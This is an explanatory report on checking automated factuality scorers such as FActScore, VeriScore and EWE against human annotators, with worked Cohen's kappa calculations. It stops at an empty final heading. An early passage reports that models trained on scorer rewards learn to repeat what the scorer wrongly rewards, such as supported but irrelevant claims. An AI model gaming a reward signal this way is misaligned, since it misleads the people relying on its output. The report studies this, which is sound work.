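# Checking automated factuality scorers for long-form model output against human annotators with Cohen's kappa

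## How a factuality scorer works and what Cohen's kappa measures

An automated factuality scorer is a program that estimates how much of a text is true. Given a long answer from a language model, it extracts claims that each carry one piece of checkable information, looks for evidence on each claim, judges whether the evidence supports it, and combines the verdicts into a score. Researchers build these programs because checking by hand is slow and expensive. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid people to check machine-written biographies of roughly 110 to 150 words, at a cost of about $4 per biography.

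Some developers now use scorers to train models as well as rank them. A model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those with higher grades. This also trains the model to repeat whatever the scorer wrongly rewards. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, examined one method whose reward counts any claim that the evidence supports, even if it is irrelevant. Of the biographies that the trained model wrote, 36% contained supported but irrelevant claims.

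To check whether a scorer is reliable, researchers ask people to label the same sentences or claims and measure how well the two sets of labels match. The plain percentage of matches can make a scorer look much better than it is, so many studies report Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the matches expected by chance.

### Why one verdict on a long answer is too coarse

A single true-or-false verdict on a whole text would give a biography with one wrong date the same mark as a biography with nothing right in it. It would also fail many texts from an accurate model. The ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues collected had about eight sentences and 35 separate facts each. If a much better model got each fact right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, about half of its biographies would still contain an error, since 0.98^35 ≈ 0.49. Min and colleagues give an example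 of two answers, one with two thirds of its facts supported and the other with a tenth, which would both score zero under an all-or-nothing rule.

Even a single sentence is often too large to label as simply supported or unsupported. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Some researchers had tried a third label for partly supported sentences, but people disagree about what counts as "partly", which lowers agreement between annotators. FActScore therefore scores each claim separately ("atomic fact" in the paper's terms) and reports factual precision, the share of a response's claims that the evidence supports.

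This score treats all claims as equally important, so a wrong birthplace lowers it as much as a wrong cause of death. It also counts a claim as true only if a particular source supports it. FActScore used Wikipedia.

### VeriScore, step by step

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) built VeriScore for texts of any kind. It keeps this design but changes what counts as a claim. Biographies consist almost entirely of checkable facts, but most answers mix facts with advice, opinion, examples and comparisons that nobody could look up. FActScore and SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) extract everything, while VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. Song and colleagues define these as descriptions of a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place or relation a reader needs to identify the things described.

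In an invented example, somebody asks a model about Marie Curie, and the answer includes this sentence: "An inspiration to us all, she grew up in Warsaw, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and died in Geneva."

**Extraction.** A language model goes through the answer one sentence at a time. With each sentence, it also receives the user's question, up to three sentences before it and one sentence after it, so that it can replace "she" with a name. From the example, it should extract "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw", "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" and "Marie Curie died in Geneva". It should extract no claim from the opening compliment. A scorer that extracts everything would probably list the compliment as a fourth claim, find no evidence for it, and lower the answer's score.

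Splitting a passage into too many claims also distorts the score. From one passage, SAFE extracted that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. What the search finds about that museum then counts several times. Other sentences can't be split without losing part of their meaning. Song and colleagues give the example of a karate championship that "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Confirming the victory and the reputation doesn't show that one solidified the other, so the claim has to stay long, and long claims are harder to check.

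**Retrieval.** The program sends each claim to Google as a search query and keeps up to ten results. It passes along each result's title, link and snippet without opening the pages.

**Verification.** The verifier, another language model, compares the claim with the list of results. Song and colleagues treat a claim as a set of parts. "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" has at least two, the prize and the year. Their four possible outcomes depend on what the results do to the parts:

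| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Supported | For every part, some result supports it and no result contradicts it |
| Contradicted | For at least one part, some result contradicts it and none supports it |
| Inconclusive (a) | For at least one part, no result supports or contradicts it |
| Inconclusive (b) | For at least one part, one result supports it and another contradicts it |

The definitions in the second and third rows overlap, since a claim with one contradicted part and one part that no result mentions fits both. This does no harm in practice because VeriScore merges the last three rows into a single label, "unsupported". Song and colleagues had noticed that search results seldom contradict a claim outright, and the language models they tried as verifiers did worse with three labels than with two.

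A drawback of the merger is that "unsupported" covers both false claims and true ones that the ten snippets don't confirm. The verifier rejected one claim, that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, because no snippet mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together. In the Curie example, the search would support the claims about Warsaw and the 1903 prize but contradict the one about Geneva, since Curie died at a sanatorium in the French Alps.

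**Scoring.** Two of the three claims have support, so factual precision is 2/3, or 0.67. (With the compliment as a fourth, unsupported claim it would have been 0.50.) Precision alone rewards a model for writing one safe sentence and stopping, so VeriScore adds a recall term. Let S be the number of supported claims in a response, N the number of claims extracted from it, and K a target number for the kind of question at hand:

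precision P = S / N  
recall R = S / K, capped at 1  
F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

VeriScore is the average of F1@K over all the responses in a domain. When S does not exceed K, F1@K simplifies to 2S / (N + K), so a higher K lowers the score. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the tested models' responses, which was 26 for biographies. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, a Meta study of a method for making models more factual, set K the same way using other models and got 43. A biography with 30 claims, 24 of them supported, has a precision of 0.80 in either study, but its F1@K is 0.86 when K is 26 and 0.66 when K is 43.

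The language models inside VeriScore also vary. Song and colleagues first prompted GPT-4 to extract claims and GPT-4o to verify them, then trained two small open models to do the same work cheaply. Chen and colleagues used those small models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore on GPT-5 and sets K to the median number of supported claims. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the evidence source, K or the judging model affected the results more than any of the training methods they compared. They also found that removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for the methods that produce long answers. An agreement study on one version of VeriScore is therefore evidence about that version. It also mostly tests precision, because people who label sentences true or false don't judge how many facts an answer should contain.

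### From claim verdicts to a sentence label

Human annotators often label whole sentences, because claims have to be extracted from the text before anyone can label them. Comparing their labels with a scorer's therefore requires combining the scorer's verdicts on the claims in each sentence into a single verdict. Chen and colleagues count a sentence as factual only if the evidence supports every claim in it. By this rule, the Curie sentence is nonfactual, since only two of its three claims are supported.

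Min and colleagues rejected this all-or-nothing standard for scoring. It is easier to defend for a comparison, because a careful person who had to label the Curie sentence "factual" or "nonfactual" would surely choose "nonfactual" too. But the standard changes how the verifier's mistakes show up.

If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and its errors are independent, a fully true sentence with three claims will be labeled nonfactual 14% of the time, and one with five claims 23% of the time. Other errors don't change the sentence's label. If the verifier rejected Warsaw and accepted Geneva, it would get two of the three Curie claims wrong, but the sentence would still be labeled nonfactual, matching the human's label. Sentence-level agreement can therefore make the verifier look worse or better than it is, depending on how many claims the sentences contain and how many of those are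 false.

When the extractor finds no claims in a sentence, such as an opinion, it makes little sense to call the sentence factual, even though it meets the "every claim" condition by default. Such sentences are one kind of undecidable item, meaning one that an annotator or scorer labels neither factual nor nonfactual. They are common in some kinds of text. VeriScore extracted 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence from GPT-4's answers to creative writing prompts, compared with 2.08 from its biographies.

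### Cohen's kappa from a two-by-two table

Suppose, then, that a person and a scorer have each labelled the same 95 sentences factual or nonfactual, with nothing left undecided. The counts are invented:

| | Scorer: factual | Scorer: nonfactual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: factual** | 42 | 10 | 52 |
| **Human: nonfactual** | 8 | 35 | 43 |
| **Total** | 50 | 45 | 95 |

Observed agreement (pₒ) is the share of sentences that the scorer and the human annotator labeled the same way. Here it is (42 + 35) / 95 = 77/95, or about 0.81.

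Some of this agreement would occur by chance. In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, Bland gives the example of an observer who answers "no" to all 100 cases without examining them. A colleague who examines the cases properly answers "no" to 80, so the two agree 80% of the time. Similarly, a scorer that labels every sentence factual will show high agreement with people on a good model's answers, because most of the sentences are true.

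The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. Keep each rater's overall label frequencies as they are, but pretend that the two raters assigned their labels independently. The person called 52 of the 95 sentences factual and the scorer 50. Under independence, the probability that both call a given sentence factual is

(52/95) × (50/95) = 0.288

and the probability that both call it nonfactual is

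(43/95) × (45/95) = 0.214

Their sum is the expected agreement, pₑ = 0.50. Kappa then compares the agreement gained over this baseline with the most that anyone could have gained:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.811 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.62

The two raters would have matched on about 48 of the 95 sentences by chance, leaving 47. They matched on 77, which is 29 more than chance predicts, or 62% of those 47. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on everything, 0 when they agree exactly as often as independence predicts, and negative when they agree less often. Bland's lazy observer gets a kappa of 0. A more conscientious observer who gives 20 "yes" answers, 10 of which match the colleague's, also agrees with the colleague on 80% of the cases but gets a kappa of 0.37.

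Kappa's chance-agreement baseline is a convention and doesn't imply that the annotator labeled items at random. The baseline also depends on the mix of labels, so kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all items belong to one category.

Kappa stays the same if the two raters are swapped, because the formula treats the scorer and the human as equal annotators and doesn't assume the human is right. It also doesn't distinguish well between errors that cancel out and errors that all go in one direction. In the table, the disagreements split 10 to 8, and the scorer labels 53% of sentences factual, close to the human's 55%. If all 18 disagreements were instead sentences that only the human called factual, the scorer's share would be 44% and the human's 63%, so the scorer would badly underestimate how truthful the model is. Kappa would still rise slightly, to 0.63, because the wider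 gap between the two shares lowers expected agreement while observed agreement stays at 0.81. Anyone who wants to use the scorer to measure factuality should also look at the four counts in the table.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio point out in their survey of these statistics, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, that two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Similarly, an annotator and a scorer that rely on the same mistaken web page will give a claim the same wrong label.

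### How precise the number is

Ninety-five sentences are a small sample, and a different 95 would have given a different kappa. Bland gives an approximate standard error for large samples:

SE(κ) = √( pₒ(1 − pₒ) / n ) / (1 − pₑ)

For the table, the standard error is √(0.811 × 0.189 / 95) / 0.498 = 0.040 / 0.498 ≈ 0.081. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of kappa, from 0.46 to 0.78. Halving its width would take four times as many sentences, or 380.

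The formula is a simplification. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt showed in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* that the standard errors then in the literature were wrong, apparently too large, and derived better ones. With labels as evenly balanced as these, their formula also gives 0.081. Both formulas treat the sentences as independent draws, which is a more serious problem. Sentences from one answer share a topic, a set of sources and often a mistake, so the true uncertainty in a study that takes many sentences from few answers is probably larger than either formula gives.

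### Is 0.62 good?

Most papers answer by quoting a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Label | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | above 0.80 |
| Substantial | above 0.60, up to 0.80 |
| Moderate | above 0.40, up to 0.60 |
| Fair | above 0.20, up to 0.40 |
| Slight | from zero up to 0.20 |
| Poor | negative |

The scorer's agreement with the human is "substantial" on this scale. Landis and Koch, who set the cut-offs, called them "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patient records into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same grade for 43% of the 149 patients from Winnipeg, with a kappa of about 0.21. The example did not establish how much agreement a fact-checking program needs.

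The labels also suggest more precision than a sample of this size supports. The interval from 0.46 to 0.78 covers most of "moderate" and nearly all of "substantial". If the scorer's verdict changed on one of the 42 sentences that both raters called factual, kappa would drop from 0.62 to 0.60, which is "moderate". Other statisticians have renamed the bands (Altman calls 0.61 to 0.80 "good"), and Bland, who prefers Altman's version, adds that what counts as good agreement depends on what the assessment is for. A scorer that only has to rank a dozen models roughly can be useful with lower agreement than one that flags individual sentences for a reader.

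It is better to compare a scorer's kappa with the kappa between two human annotators on the same items than with any fixed scale. If two careful annotators reach 0.65 with each other, a scorer that reaches 0.62 is about as good as a third annotator. If they reach 0.90, the same scorer agrees with them much less than they agree with each other.

### Coefficients for more raters

Studies with several annotators often report a statistic related to Cohen's kappa. Scott's pi differs only in its baseline, which pools the two raters' labels and assumes that both draw from the same frequencies. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more raters by counting agreeing pairs and, despite its name, generalises Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, as Artstein and Poesio explain. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreements instead of agreements, so it can handle missing labels and treat some disagreements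 as worse than others.

The choice of coefficient makes almost no difference on the 95 sentences. Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi are both 0.619, and Krippendorff's alpha is 0.621. With two raters, Fleiss' kappa equals Scott's pi. The coefficients differ more when raters use the labels at very different rates. In the variant where all 18 disagreements go in the same direction, Cohen's kappa is 0.63 and Scott's pi is 0.62, because pi's baseline for chance agreement does not fall as the raters' label rates diverge.

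## FActScore: validation by percent agreement and error rate

FActScore predates the other scorers described so far. To validate it, Min and colleagues had people label the claims in about 500 biographies, then ran their program on the same biographies and compared the results. They reported the percentage of claims on which two annotators agreed as evidence that the human labels were reliable, and the gap between the program's score and the human score as evidence that the program was reliable. They did not calculate kappa at either stage.

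### Collecting the labels

Min and colleagues sampled 183 people who have Wikipedia pages, from the very famous to the very obscure, and asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI for a biography of each. Only PerplexityAI searched the web before answering. Excluding refusals, the biographies contained roughly 17,000 claims. InstructGPT drafted the claims and human annotators revised them, splitting drafts in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.

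A second group of annotators checked each claim against English Wikipedia. They were freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise, earned $15 to $25 an hour and had passed a two-hour qualification test. Each task covered all three biographies of one person and took about 25 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per claim.

The annotators chose between three labels. "Supported" meant that Wikipedia showed the claim to be definitely correct. "Irrelevant" meant that the claim no longer had anything to do with the request. Everything else was "Not-supported", whether Wikipedia contradicted the claim or didn't mention it. Annotators were instructed to ignore other sources and their own knowledge. The instructions also included rules for some grey areas. A misleading half-truth counted as Not-supported, such as a claim that Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Burton divorced that left out their remarriage.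 A claim that a certain film was an actor's breakthrough counted as Supported if the film was at least one of the actor's important ones.

There was no label for "I can't tell", so a claim that the evidence left undecidable went under Not-supported. This probably raised agreement. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of model errors, uses only two labels because a neutral one had caused most of the disagreements between annotators. Like VeriScore's "unsupported", Not-supported includes some true claims. Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported ChatGPT claims about obscure people and searched the whole web for them. Three were true, including the title of a memoir that Wikipedia didn't mention. (Amatya and colleagues later had annotators judge the same claims against both web and Wikipedia evidence.)

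The label Irrelevant covers two situations. In the first, a claim depends on an earlier claim that has failed. For example, one biography of Ylona Garcia said that she had appeared in a show that Wikipedia doesn't connect with her. The claim that she appeared in it is Not-supported, and the next claim, that it is a TV show, is Irrelevant even though it may be true, because a corrected biography would not mention the show. In the second, the whole sentence is off the subject, as when a biography of John Estes describes the actor William Estes. Off-topic sentences appeared in 24.7% of PerplexityAI's biographies, compared with 0.5% of InstructGPT's and 1.3% of ChatGPT's, because PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the request.

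Not-supported and Irrelevant claims both lower the score. The human FActScores of 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI match the published label shares only if Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator. Without them, the scores would be about 49%, 65% and 85%. Some later work drops them. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) uses the ChatGPT labels as ground truth with only Supported and Not-supported claims, and reports a human precision of 0.62.

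### What 96%, 90% and 88% are worth

Two annotators labelled one task in ten. They gave the same label to 96% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies, 90% in ChatGPT's and 88% in PerplexityAI's. The rough kappa estimates below are this report's own calculations, and they assume that both annotators used the three labels at the published rates.

| Biographies | Supported / Not-supported / Irrelevant (%) | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Estimated κ |
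|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 / 43.4 / 14.1 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 / 32.1 / 9.7 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 / 12.2 / 16.3 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

For ChatGPT, expected agreement is 0.583² + 0.321² + 0.097² ≈ 0.45, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.82. The gap between InstructGPT and PerplexityAI is 8 percentage points in raw agreement but 0.20 in kappa. PerplexityAI's biographies contain more supported claims, so two annotators would agree more often by chance.

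These values are high for this kind of work, but the sample is small. A tenth of the 183 people is about 18, so each value covers several hundred claims from only 16 to 18 biographies. The labels within a biography also depend on one another. If only one annotator accepts that a film was an actor's debut, the other has to mark the claims about the film's director and year as Irrelevant, so one difference of opinion will probably count as three disagreements.

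Later studies with similar tasks got lower agreement. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two graduate students labeled 200 claims from the FActScore dataset and agreed on 73%. The small model GPT-5 nano agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77%, but with only 200 claims, this difference is too small to rank the model above a student. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) used medical claims, where the evidence is harder to read, and its experts needed about six minutes per claim. Two of them agreed on 69% of the claims they checked for factual precision, with a kappa of 0.52.

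Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, kept FActScore's three labels and also had two annotators label one tenth of the data, but they chose biography subjects who share their names with other people. Agreement was 74.4% for biographies by Llama-13b-chat, 85.3% for Tulu and 84.2% for ChatGPT. The annotators had to work out which namesake a passage was about before they could check it. One Llama biography of "Dick Hanley" combined a swimmer's birth year with the death year of a namesake from American football. Each claim has support somewhere on Wikipedia, so the passage gets a FActScore of 100% although it describes no real person.

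The kappa estimate above can be repeated for these biographies, in which annotators marked between 78% and 92% of claims as Supported. Kappa is less than 0.3 for Llama, about 0.5 for Tulu and slightly below zero for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT value is hard to believe. Only ten passages per model had two annotators, and those ten probably had a higher error rate than the other ninety. The estimates for FActScore could be off for the same reason, but by less, because its labels are more evenly spread.

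### Why the annotators disagreed

Min and colleagues sorted a sample of disagreements by cause. All their examples come from PerplexityAI's biographies.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim can be read in more than one way | 21% | Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. He patented a metal detector, but Alexander Graham Bell had invented one decades earlier |
| The claim is subjective | 21% | Chadwick Boseman became a pioneer. Wikipedia only quotes a journalist who thought so |
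| Wikipedia implies the claim but doesn't state it | 16% | Jack Leach "has since" joined England's Test cricket team. He is a member, but the starting date is unclear |
| The answer depends on how strict the annotator is | 11% | A building was Edmonton's first with LEED certification. Wikipedia calls it the first to reach LEED Gold |
| An annotator made a mistake | 21% | Leach bats left-handed. The evidence is in a table on the England team's page |
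| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 5% | Tim Fischer became an ambassador in 2009 according to the text and in 2008 according to a table |
| Two people have similar names | 5% | Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso |

The top four rows add up to 69%, which Min and colleagues round to 70% and attribute to claims that are really debatable. In these rows, two careful people can read the same Wikipedia page and defend different labels, which violates the assumption in FActScore's definition that nobody can dispute whether a source supports a claim. Training annotators more wouldn't remove these disagreements, although stricter rules could hide some of them by dictating an answer. If the same proportions hold for all the doubly labelled PerplexityAI claims, about 8 claims in 100 were debatable and 2 or 3 showed a plain mistake.

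The paper doesn't give the sample size, but the percentages are exactly what 19 cases would produce (4, 4, 3, 2, 4, 1 and 1). If there were only 19, the 95% confidence interval for the debatable share runs from about 46% to 85%. It is also impossible to find mistakes from disagreements in the nine in ten tasks that had only one annotator. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 of PerplexityAI's Not-supported claims and found that 3 had the wrong label.

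### Error rate and item-level accuracy

The automated version of FActScore gives a language model five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, followed by the claim and the question "True or False?". Some variants add a second check, called nonparametric probability. It blanks out each piece of the claim in turn, estimates from Wikipedia's text how likely the missing piece is, and accepts the claim if the average likelihood is high enough. The second check helps when a model bases its answer on the person's name. Several variants accepted the false claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, but the second check rejected it because of a passage that calls him a Canadian architect.

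Min and colleagues' main measure was the error rate, the absolute difference in percentage points between the program's score for a model and the human score. In an appendix they also measured how well the program judged individual claims. Let G be the set of claims that people labelled Not-supported and P the set that the program labelled Not-supported:

F1 = 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|)

This F1 measures how well the program finds unsupported claims and is unrelated to VeriScore's F1@K. Error rate and F1 ranked the variants differently. On ChatGPT's biographies, a small LLaMA model combined with the second check gave a score of 58.7%. The human score was 58.3%, so its error rate was 0.4 points, but its F1 was 70.5. ChatGPT as verifier, without the second check, gave 65.1%. Its error rate of 6.8 points was little better than the 8.3 points from deciding every claim by a coin toss, but its F1 was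 higher, at 80.2.

The published figures allow a rough reconstruction of the verdicts behind these numbers, which is again this report's own calculation. It counts a claim as unsupported whenever the human annotators did not mark it Supported, and it assumes that the score and the F1 come from the same verdicts.

| Per 1,000 claims in ChatGPT's biographies | LLaMA with second check | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
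| Unsupported according to people | 417 | 417 |
| Unsupported according to the program | 413 | 349 |
| Unsupported according to both | 293 | 307 |
| Wrongly accepted by the program | 124 | 110 |
| Wrongly rejected by the program | 120 | 42 |
| All wrong verdicts | 244 | 152 |
| Estimated κ with people | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The LLaMA variant gets almost a quarter of the claims wrong, but its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancel in its overall score. ChatGPT makes far fewer mistakes, most of them in the same direction. With N claims, A wrong acceptances and R wrong rejections, the share of wrong verdicts is (A + R) / N. The error rate is instead the difference between the program's score and the human score, which is (A − R) / N. It is zero whenever A equals R, even if the program is wrong about a large share of the claims.

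So a low error rate doesn't show that the program can pick out the false sentences in an answer, nor does good item-level agreement show that its total is unbiased. Neither program agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. If Not-supported and Irrelevant are merged, the annotators' kappa with each other on ChatGPT's biographies would be at least 0.79, under the same assumption about label shares as before.

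The cancellation is also fragile, because it depends on how many of the claims are true. In the reconstruction, the LLaMA variant rejects about 21% of supported claims and accepts about 30% of unsupported ones. At those rates its errors balance only for a model with a precision near 59%, which happens to be ChatGPT's. For a model with 95% precision it would give a score of about 77%. On PerplexityAI's biographies it did underestimate precision, by 9.9 points. (The rates themselves also vary. At the same rates it should have overestimated InstructGPT by about 8 points, but it underestimated it by 1.4.)

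The paper's headline error rate, below 2%, comes from using the human scores to pick the best variant for each model. No single variant stayed below 2 points on all three models. Min and colleagues recommend running two variants on any new model and reporting how well the results correlate. The LLaMA variant with the second check and the ChatGPT variant without it both ranked the three models in the same order as people did, but ranking three models is a much easier test than matching their human scores.

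### Later replications

Errors can also cancel between biographies. In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the scorer with the open model Mistral 7B and tested it on 44 of the labelled ChatGPT biographies. Its average score was 0.640, compared with 0.626 from human annotators. But the error on a single biography had a standard deviation of 0.128, so individual scores were often off by 10 percentage points or more, even though the averages differed by only 1.4. The machine scores were also only about half as spread out as the human ones (standard deviations of 0.127 and 0.238), so the scorer tended to overrate bad biographies and underrate good ones. Marinescu and colleagues take the absolute error for each biography before averaging, which prevents errors from cancelling between biographies but not within one.

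In 2025 the FActScore labels served for another test. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, replaced the original commercial models, some of which were no longer available, with open ones. They had four open models verify the claims and compared the resulting scores with the human ones:

| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Sum of absolute errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | |
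| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 27.8 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 55.6 |

All four scorers ranked the three models correctly, even Olmo, which overestimated InstructGPT by almost 25 points. Qwen came closest on InstructGPT, within 0.3 points, but was off by 19 points on PerplexityAI. Validating Qwen on InstructGPT's biographies alone would have made it look nearly perfect. Lage and Ostermann report no item-level measure, so it isn't known whether Gemma, which had the smallest total error, also judges individual claims best.

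Lage and Ostermann's final scorer uses Olmo to extract claims and Gemma to verify them. They ran it on ten models that Min and colleagues had scored automatically. The new scores correlate with the old ones at over 0.99 but are much lower. ChatGPT gets 46.5%, compared with 71.6% and 60.4% from the two original variants. Correlation is not affected by such a shift, so it supports using the new scorer to rank models but not to estimate what share of a model's claims is true. These biographies have no human labels that would show which level is right. On ChatGPT's earlier biographies, Gemma's score was within 2 points of the human score, but that test used the human-revised claims. Olmo's extraction may account for part of the drop, and Lage and Ostermann did not test the two steps together against human scores.

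## The EWE study: sentences labelled factual, nonfactual or "unable to decide"

The models that wrote the FActScore biographies did not use the program that later scored them. Chen and colleagues' system, EWE (Explicit Working Memory), is harder to evaluate because it runs VeriScore's fact-checker while a language model is writing and has the model rewrite sentences that fail. They also used VeriScore to measure how factual the finished text was, so a higher score could mean that EWE writes more true sentences, or only that more of its false sentences pass VeriScore's check. They therefore asked people to label sentences from EWE and from an ordinary retrieval system, and compared both sets of labels with VeriScore's verdicts.

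### Writing with the fact-checker switched on

EWE adds a memory to Meta's model Llama 3.1 and fills it at the start with passages relevant to the user's question. EWE pauses the model at set intervals and, if the model has finished a new sentence, extracts the claims with VeriScore's extractor, looks them up on Google and runs VeriScore's verifier. A sentence stays if the search results support every claim in it. Otherwise EWE deletes it, puts the relevant search results into the memory and has the model write another. In the paper's example, the model writes that bird of paradise plants prefer a dry atmosphere, but the search finds that they thrive at 60 to 70% humidity.

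The new sentence can also fail. In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues explain that EWE rewrites a sentence only once and that the rewrite isn't always better. EWE's final text therefore still contains many claims that VeriScore rejects.

With the larger Llama model (70 billion parameters), EWE's VeriScore F1 was 0.9 to 5.9 points higher than the retrieval baseline's on four sets of prompts. The baseline gives the model ten retrieved passages along with the question and has no fact-checker. On 50 prompts from LongFact, a set of questions that call for answers of several paragraphs, most of EWE's gain came from writing more supported claims, which labels on single sentences don't measure. The best-scoring form of EWE had a precision of 72.1%, against 70.7% for the baseline, and a recall of 79.4%, against 75.6%.

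### Six annotators and 120 labels

The first version of the paper, from December 2024, had no human evaluation. Chen and colleagues added one before they presented the work at the ACL conference in July 2025.

Chen and colleagues randomly selected 100 samples from EWE and 100 from the retrieval baseline. They grouped sentences by the number of nonfactual claims VeriScore had found in each, then drew at random and equally from every group. Six annotators saw each sentence with the full response and the original prompt, and could search the web. They produced 120 annotations, and Chen and colleagues excluded the 25 marked "unable to decide". On the remaining 95, Cohen's kappa between the annotators and VeriScore was 0.61 for the baseline's sentences and 0.65 for EWE's.

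Under the study's short instructions, annotators were to label a sentence factual only if they could find sources for all its claims, and they could choose "unable to decide" if it contained no claims.

This rule doesn't separate false sentences from unconfirmed ones. Suppose a response correctly names the schoolteacher of some village in 1890 and no web page mentions her. An annotator who follows the instructions can't label the sentence "factual". The stated reason for choosing "unable to decide" doesn't apply either, because the sentence makes a claim, so the annotator has to choose "nonfactual". VeriScore treats unconfirmed claims the same way, so its labels and the human labels mean nearly the same thing. The comparison is therefore fair, but kappa measures agreement about what a web search can confirm. Agreement with VeriScore would probably have been lower if people with access to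 archives and specialist books had judged whether the sentences were true.

Annotators could also answer from memory if they felt confident, since Chen and colleagues encouraged them to search when they were unsure. FActScore's annotators, by contrast, had to ignore what they already knew. If a confident annotator was wrong, a correct VeriScore label counted as a disagreement.

"Unable to decide" is also vaguer in practice than in the instructions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that annotators might have chosen it for various reasons, such as a sentence containing no claims. Annotators who found two contradictory sources or couldn't follow a technical sentence might well have picked it too. These answers make up 21% of all labels, so kappa depends on how one counts them.

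The sampling probably raised agreement. Drawing evenly from the groups provides enough sentences with rejected claims, but it also gives easy cases extra weight. Suppose VeriScore is right about 60% of the claims it rejects and all the claims it accepts, and its errors are independent. A sentence is then nonfactual 60% of the time if it has one rejected claim, 84% if it has two, and 94% if it has three, because VeriScore has to be wrong about every rejected claim to mislabel the sentence. Sentences with several rejected claims are probably much rarer in ordinary text than in this sample. The sampling also changed the share of factual sentences, which affects kappa separately.

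### A difference of about one sentence

Chen and colleagues conclude from the two kappas that using VeriScore during writing "has indeed enhanced the factuality of EWE". Their reasons are that a kappa above 0.61 is considered substantial agreement and that kappa does not fall when EWE writes the text.

The first reason relies on Landis and Koch's scale, on which the baseline's 0.61 is the lowest value that counts as "substantial". On McHugh's stricter scale, values from 0.60 to 0.79 are "moderate". A medical study, *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, applies both scales.

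Checking the second reason requires a larger sample. The paper does not give the number of usable labels for each system. If the 95 labels were split about evenly between the systems, each kappa comes from about 47 sentences. If people and VeriScore also each called half of those sentences factual, the agreement expected by chance is 0.5. They then agreed on about 38 of the 47 sentences for a kappa of 0.61, and about 39 for a kappa of 0.65.

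Under the same assumptions, the approximate formula for kappa's standard error gives these intervals:

| | κ | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval baseline | 0.61 | 0.116 | 0.38 to 0.84 |
| EWE | 0.65 | 0.111 | 0.43 to 0.87 |
| Difference | 0.04 | 0.160 | −0.27 to 0.35 |

The standard error of the difference is √(0.116² + 0.111²). The confidence interval for the difference includes a large improvement, but also a fall in kappa of 0.27, which would take VeriScore from "substantial" agreement on the baseline's text to "fair" agreement on EWE's. There is therefore no sign that agreement fell, but a fall can't be ruled out. With the same two kappas, about 240 usable labels per system would have been enough to rule out a fall of more than 0.10, and about 2,900 to rule out any fall.

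The conclusion is still unsupported under other assumptions. If each system had 60 annotations and all 25 exclusions came from EWE's, the interval for the difference would run from −0.28 to 0.36. The labels may also have been unbalanced, since groups of equal size don't guarantee equal numbers of factual and nonfactual sentences. With four groups, for zero, one, two, and three or more rejected claims, VeriScore would have labelled a quarter of the sentences factual. If the annotators also labelled a quarter factual, the intervals would widen to 0.34–0.88 for the baseline and 0.39–0.91 for EWE.

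In a successor study, several of the same researchers had people label claims instead of sentences.

### What the paper leaves out

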